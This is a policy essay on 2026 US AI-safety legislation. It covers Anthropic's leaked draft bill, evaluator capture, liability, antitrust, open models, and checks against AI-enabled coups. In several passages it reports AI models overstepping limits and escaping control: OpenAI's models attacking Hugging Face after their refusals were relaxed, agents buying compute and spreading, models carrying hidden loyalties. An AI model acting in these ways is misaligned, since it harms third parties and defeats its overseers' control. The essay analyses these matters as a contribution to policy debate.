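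Some conservatives, however, supported regulation. The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, called the July FRONTIER bill "a serious step forward", according to Capitol Releases. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders signed by groups including the conservative Institute for Family Studies, alongside Public Citizen and Common Cause.

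Those signatories accepted that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards, along with mandatory independent audits and a federal law that left states free to go further. Economic Security Project Action and Demand Progress Action, which campaign against corporate power, also signed. They worry more that the laboratories will write the regulation than that it will shut out the laboratories' competitors.

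### The evidence of danger

A company can profit from a rule that is still worth having if the danger is real. But much of the evidence of danger comes from the companies, which makes it less reliable. A warning that a model is too powerful to release also advertises the model, and Anthropic was selling shares to the public that autumn. In a September forecast reported by Axios, Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, warned that AI agents could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. He considered a loss of control "entirely possible".

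Some of the evidence went against the companies' commercial interests. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed that their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and some wanted to stop training new ones. VandeHei and Allen reported that Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic had postponed releases and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. A company that only wanted to frighten Congress could have done so without delaying its own work. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face harmed another company and led to an investigation by California's attorney general, so it is unlikely to have been a marketing exercise.

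All this is a good reason to let outsiders check what the laboratories find. It helps less in deciding which checks Congress should choose, and companies can use true warnings to argue for the rules that suit them best. A draft bill that Anthropic wrote in private gives a better idea of which rules those were.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Politico published the confidential draft bill on 16 October, after Anthropic circulated it among members of Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill put into legal form the proposals Anthropic had been making to federal and state lawmakers since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

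Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. California's SB 53 uses the same numbers to decide what a company must disclose. The draft's test for blocking a release is much more demanding, mostly because the risk must be imminent. A model that could help someone develop a pathogen over the next year poses a foreseeable risk, but a court might not consider it imminent.

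The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to issue the order. The judge would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The judge would also have had to consider how the order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not require the judge to consider the harm of not issuing the order.

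Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. But they could certify themselves, and laboratories could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. The draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI and stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

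| Provision in Anthropic's draft | Value for safety | Value for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Company security rules | High; Hashim prefers them to FRONTIER's | Low, if the company already follows similar rules |
| Rules on containment failures and automated research | High | Low |
| Self-certified evaluators | Low | High; audits are cheaper and gentler |
| Blocking only by court order | Mixed; prevents arbitrary orders but may be too slow | High |
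| No state power to suspend a model | None | High |

The court procedure is the hardest of these to judge. Bernstein's case suggests an independent judge as one protection, and no judge had approved the June export order against Anthropic. Hashim thinks the draft came from a company that wanted to protect itself after a "capricious" executive branch had targeted it. A fairer version could have kept the judge, told the court to weigh the danger of release as well, and allowed a short emergency halt during the case.

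The draft is poor evidence for Sacks's version of regulatory capture. Weak audits and a high threshold for blocking would burden a competitor very little, so they would not keep competitors out. The draft fits the other meaning of the term much better, in which a company works to keep regulation of itself mild. It also resembles Anthropic's position on SB 1047 in 2024, when the company preferred paying for harm afterward to letting officials intervene beforehand. Anthropic's public and private policies differed in October, since Amodei had called for stronger oversight the month before. Part of the difference may be because the draft dates from June.

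Anthropic responded quickly to the criticism. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough", and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In his November essay, Amodei then called for evaluators inside the laboratories and for government authority to block training as well as releases. Both proposals go well beyond the leaked draft. It is hard to tell whether the company had changed its mind or had found that its first proposal was unpopular. A revised draft would help settle this, particularly if it let officials set standards for the evaluators Anthropic pays.

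## How safety rules can limit concentrated power

Anthropic's leaked draft and the three bills in Congress would regulate almost the same companies, but they divide authority very differently among laboratories, evaluators, judges and officials. Details like these largely determine whether a safety rule makes a few companies or officials more powerful. Opponents of gatekeeping fear that rules will protect large companies from competition, that users will lose control of tools they depend on, and that whoever controls AI will rule everyone else. A design that addresses one of these fears often does nothing about the others, and some designs make a disaster more likely.

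### Thresholds and fixed costs

Suppose, for illustration, that safety rules cost every AI developer $5 million a year in staff, tests and paperwork. That is 10 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million, 1 percent at $500 million and 0.01 percent at $50 billion. Relative to revenue, the smallest company pays a thousand times as much as the largest. The table compares this flat cost with two alternatives as a share of each company's revenue.

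| Annual revenue | Every company pays $5 million | Companies below $500 million pay nothing | Same $15 million total, shared by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0% | 0.03% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% | 0.03% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

The exemption removes the whole burden from the smallest company and changes nothing for the other two. It also penalizes growth past the cutoff, because a company with $499 million in revenue pays nothing while one with $501 million pays the full $5 million. If a company that crosses the cutoff keeps ten cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $50 million in sales to recover the cost, so its owners might prefer to stay small or sell to a larger rival. The Institute for Security and Technology made a similar criticism of the federal plan that OpenAI published in June 2026. It called the plan's audits and pre-release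 tests a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier tier, and pointed out that OpenAI had not said where the threshold would be or who would pay.

If the companies shared the same total in proportion to revenue, the smallest would pay about $15,000 and the largest $14.8 million. A government could fund outside tests this way by collecting the fees and paying the testers itself, but each company would still have to pay its own safety staff, so some fixed cost would remain.

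Revenue thresholds help address the fear that safety rules will protect incumbents, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A revenue-based exemption like SB 53's would cover a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell, a small company that downloads a strong open model and trains away its safeguards, or one that builds a specialized biological model. President Biden's 2023 executive order addressed the last case by setting the compute threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than for others.

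A government could require a short screening test for every potentially dangerous model and reserve the expensive duties for developers whose models' scores suggest dangerous capabilities. Someone would still have to choose the score that triggers those duties. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers capability thresholds the right structure but does not think AI laboratories should set them alone (*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, 2026).

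### Public computing

Public computing lowers the cost of research instead of the cost of complying with rules. A government buys or rents chips and gives researchers and start-ups time on them. California's CalCompute is still a plan, but Britain opened Isambard-AI in Bristol in 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. The largest private data centers held the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s at the end of that year. Isambard-AI would need about a year and a half to reach 10^26 operations if it ran at 40 percent of its maximum speed and did nothing else.

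A system of that size cannot compete with the leading laboratories, but it is large enough to test open models for flaws. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that when only a few companies can build the best models, only their own researchers have the deep access that safety work needs. Public chips solve part of this problem, but researchers also need access to the weights. Developers can provide it by publishing the weights or by letting outsiders study them under supervision.

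The office that allocates computing time becomes a small gatekeeper. It can limit favoritism by having outside scientists review applications and by publishing its decisions. Public systems add little safety risk as long as they remain well behind the frontier and their operators know who is using them. A public system as large as the biggest private ones would need the same security as a leading laboratory. It would also give the government its own frontier model, which is what many libertarians fear most.

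### Evaluators, and how companies or officials can capture them

Outside evaluators give the public a view of what the strongest companies are building, as long as the evaluators remain independent. This helps address the fear of unchecked private power, but it does little for start-ups or users.

Government testers may depend on AI companies for knowledge. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI, the federal testing office, would develop its methods with the companies it tests. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the government lacks the model access, methods and specialists to do the work alone today, but could acquire them. It also warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party involved. It recommends the ordinary procedure for binding federal rules, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from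 anyone and gives reasons for each change.

Testers may also hope to work for the companies later. There is good evidence of this problem at the US patent office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. AI testers have even more reason to think about their next job, because laboratories pay far more than the government does. Cooling-off periods would help, though they might also discourage good specialists from joining the agency.

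The White House can capture an agency too, for example by having it delay the models of a company that has criticized the president. A deadline limits this power, but Congress must decide what happens when the deadline passes. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer could release the model if CAISI had not finished, so cutting the agency's staff would weaken the law without changing its text. If the developer had to keep waiting, officials could block a model by doing nothing, as they could with Daniel Bernstein's encryption code. A reasonable compromise would be to let the developer release the model by default but allow the agency to ask a judge for one short extension.

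Private evaluators have a conflict of interest when the companies they examine choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports a two-year experiment that tested a remedy at industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants polluted less.

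AI regulators could copy the central pool and the rechecks fairly easily. Random assignment would be harder because there are only about five frontier laboratories and a few qualified evaluators. A model's ability to escape control is also harder to measure than smoke, so even an honest AI evaluator could be wrong. But the experiment is better evidence about auditors' incentives than anything yet available from AI, and it counts against Anthropic's leaked draft, which let laboratories pay self-certified evaluators.

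Evaluators also need complete information. Under OpenAI's plan, a company would write its own safety framework, report on its own compliance and decide what to redact. An annual audit would check whether the company had followed its framework, but not whether the report was complete. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that companies file a confidential, unredacted copy with the regulator, which would be a very small burden.

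### Liability

Under liability rules, a company can release what it likes but must pay for any harm it causes. These rules appeal to people who fear officials, because nobody needs permission, and they cost a careful start-up little in advance. Their main weakness is that a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but a developer worth $50 million has an expected loss of only $50,000 a year, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on precautions. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but insurers would then decide who could release a model, and they might prefer large companies with long records.

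Courts may also struggle to determine what caused the harm, and fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. The law is especially unsettled for open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya knows of no precedent for deciding whether a company was negligent if its open model later enabled a large attack.

The case for liability is much clearer when a company runs the AI agent. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that companies should be liable for what their agents do. Such a rule would fall most heavily on companies that run thousands of agents and can afford to pay. It would place no burden on someone who only publishes weights, but it would therefore leave damage done by modified copies to other laws.

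### Antitrust

Antitrust is the most direct remedy for private power, and it gives dissatisfied customers other suppliers to choose from. Competition authorities can block mergers, forbid exclusive deals and, rarely, break companies up. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing power and engineers, and make it harder for AI developers to switch cloud providers.

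More competition can also improve safety because fewer applications then depend on any one model. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a flaw in a dominant model with those that let computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. But more competitors make a race harder to slow. American law also prohibits many agreements between competitors to restrict output, so laboratories that privately agreed to pause could face prosecution. Congress could exempt safety agreements, but that might protect a real cartel, which is another reason to have officials set the pace of development.

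Antitrust is also slow. The US government sued Google over internet search in October 2020, and the trial judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025. A comparable case against an AI company could outlast several generations of its models.

### The same tests for open and closed models

Many open-source developers suspect that the mandatory tests Anthropic proposed for all sufficiently capable models are aimed at them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observes that laboratories with closed models benefit when officials examine open ones more closely.

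A test of hacking ability in July 2026 would have raised more concern about the closed American models than about Kimi K3. When UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3, it scored 32.2 percent overall, while the best American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Mishcon de Reya argues that a rule based on capability is also easier to defend in law than one based on openness, because regulators usually care about foreseeable harm, not how a company licenses its product.

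The law would still have to define equal treatment. If testers examine only the product that customers receive, a closed model gets credit for safeguards that its developer can switch off. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for an internal test when the models attacked Hugging Face, and it took about ten days to identify the problem. Testers should therefore examine both open and closed models without safeguards. They could then credit a closed developer for controls that it proves effective, including controls on its own employees.

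An open developer could earn similar credit by removing dangerous abilities from the model itself. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, by leaving data about hacking out of its training. The model scored 81.0 percent on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that data, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The method evidently works, but not very well yet. K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than its predecessor, and someone with the missing data could probably train some of the ability back in.

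Removing dual-use skills from public weights would also take them away from defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor list this among measures that they expect, with few exceptions, to make society less resilient. When Hugging Face was attacked, it used an open model to investigate because closed models would not help. A sensible compromise would be to remove only the most dangerous skills from public weights and give approved defenders a fuller version, provided that small organizations can get approval before they need it.

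### Checks on whoever holds the strongest systems

Most safety rules control what a company may release. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines what a few people could do with AI systems they keep for themselves. Coup plotters have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. The paper describes three ways advanced AI could make that cooperation unnecessary and recommends checks against each.

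| How a small group could seize power | Main check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them | Systems that obey the law and refuse to help with a coup | In a crisis, people may disagree about what the law requires |
| Developers build in secret loyalties, which also spread to military systems | Outside audits of models and their training | Auditors may miss a well-hidden loyalty |
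| A few people keep superhuman skills in hacking, weapons design or strategy to themselves | Shared access, and several independent suppliers for critical systems | More people could leak or misuse the systems |

Nobody has staged such a coup, and the argument assumes AI that can do the work of most soldiers or officials. But the checks would also help against smaller abuses, such as an executive who uses an unreleased model to spy on critics.

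Some of the checks would extend existing laws. SB 53 makes large developers report on the risks of using their models internally. Those reports would show more about who holds power if they also stated who can use the strongest model, how much computing each of those users gets and who can turn off the model's safeguards. Developers could send these details confidentially to a regulator and a legislative committee, which would keep the information from thieves.

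Whistleblowers are especially important here, because an engineer whose employer tells them to build a hidden loyalty into a model may be the only person outside the plot who knows about it. SB 53 protects only employees who work on serious risks, so it might not cover that engineer. A broader law could protect anyone at a laboratory, including contractors, who reports an attempt to give one person secret control over a model. Government employees and soldiers would need similar protection.

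Officials need checks as much as companies do. If the government could block a model's release but keep using the model itself, it would gain the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Congress could put different agencies in charge of blocking models and using them, and require the government to tell a court and both parties in Congress whenever it used a blocked model. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan fear that controls on AI will steadily expand the state's power. They see an early warning in the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

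A model can be shared without being published. Giving access to a dozen institutions, such as courts, legislatures, rival companies and research institutes, would end one group's exclusive control without making the model available to every criminal. Each institution would need good security, and some risk of theft would remain because a spy might find the weakest one.

### The case against spreading capability

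People who favor tighter control argue that the number of people with access matters in itself. Suppose ten closely watched organizations have a dangerous model, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of attempting a mass attack. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is about 0.1 percent. If a million anonymous people have the model and each has only a one-in-a-million chance, it rises to 63 percent. These figures are invented, most attempts would fail, and the example leaves out the much greater harm that one organization with exclusive control might do. Still, it shows why even very rare malice is a serious problem when access is wide.

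Evidence about biology has strengthened this case. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Troubleshooting is the most worrying of these, because an amateur cannot learn from a textbook why a particular experiment failed. Even with a model's help, an amateur would still need materials and laboratory practice.

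Restrictions also give defenders time, but how much is uncertain. AISI measured the gap between closed and open models, but cautioned that it does not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Restrictions would be more valuable if open models took longer to catch up.

### The resilience argument

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong, whatever the source. They reject "nonproliferation", their term for policies that limit who can get powerful AI, such as licensing or a ban on open weights. Like Jeremy Howard in 2023, they doubt that licensing would stop criminals and think that enforcing it would require intrusive surveillance. In their view, nonproliferation would also make a few companies more powerful and leave society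 poorly prepared if someone stole a model or found a cheaper way to train one.

Their 2026 essay argues that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has no physical bottleneck equivalent to enriched uranium, so restrictions cause a delay of a few months at most. This understates how much training depends on advanced chips, which are scarce and, as Mishcon de Reya notes, physically traceable.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose fairly ordinary defenses. Schools, hospitals and power companies would use AI to look for weaknesses in their own networks, and more organizations would pay people who report flaws. Companies that make synthetic DNA would screen orders, governments would track dangerous materials, and trusted experts would try to get around the controls. None of this gives anyone new power over AI developers, and most of it would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

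They support the argument with the history of automated tools that find software flaws. These tools have outperformed people for years and are free to download, yet they have mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems best. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because most of the older tools only find flaws, while an AI agent can also carry out the attack. They also admit that earlier changes were painful, and that teenagers could once take down major shopping sites.

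By September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan thought it plausible that AI agents would give attackers the advantage in computer security. They also admitted they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. These concessions weaken their case for leaving strong models unrestricted, but they also add to the reasons for improving defenses.

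Their argument is less convincing on biology. They reason that information about biological weapons is already online and that existing defenses will work as well against attackers who use AI. DNA screening should stop an amateur whether the instructions came from a website or a model. But if AI increases the number of capable amateurs, screening will have to catch more orders. Since vaccines take so long to develop, biology remains the best candidate for restricting models in addition to building resilience.

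Governments have not done nearly enough of this work. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defense. They had a reason to emphasize the neglect, because they were announcing a research organization whose program includes resilience, but their explanation for it is persuasive. Resilience needs money and cooperation from thousands of organizations, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order.

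Officials are also reluctant to share power. Leicht argues in *The New AI Policy Frontier* that governments have mostly let technologies decentralize when they failed to see how important those technologies were, as with the internet. He concedes that proposals to decentralize AI are not a complete plan against catastrophe. But he points out that many catastrophic scenarios involve a collapse of political institutions, so keeping those institutions strong is also a safety measure.

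Narayanan and Kapoor accept that protecting against a superintelligent AI can conflict with protecting against the people who own it. Many of their proposals, including whistleblower protection, incident reporting and early-warning systems, should help against either danger. Others, such as releasing more open models and having several competing regulators, would spread power but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously for now and be ready to change course. Congress could merge the regulators again if that went badly, but it could not withdraw models already published, so a change in policy on open models would affect only later releases.
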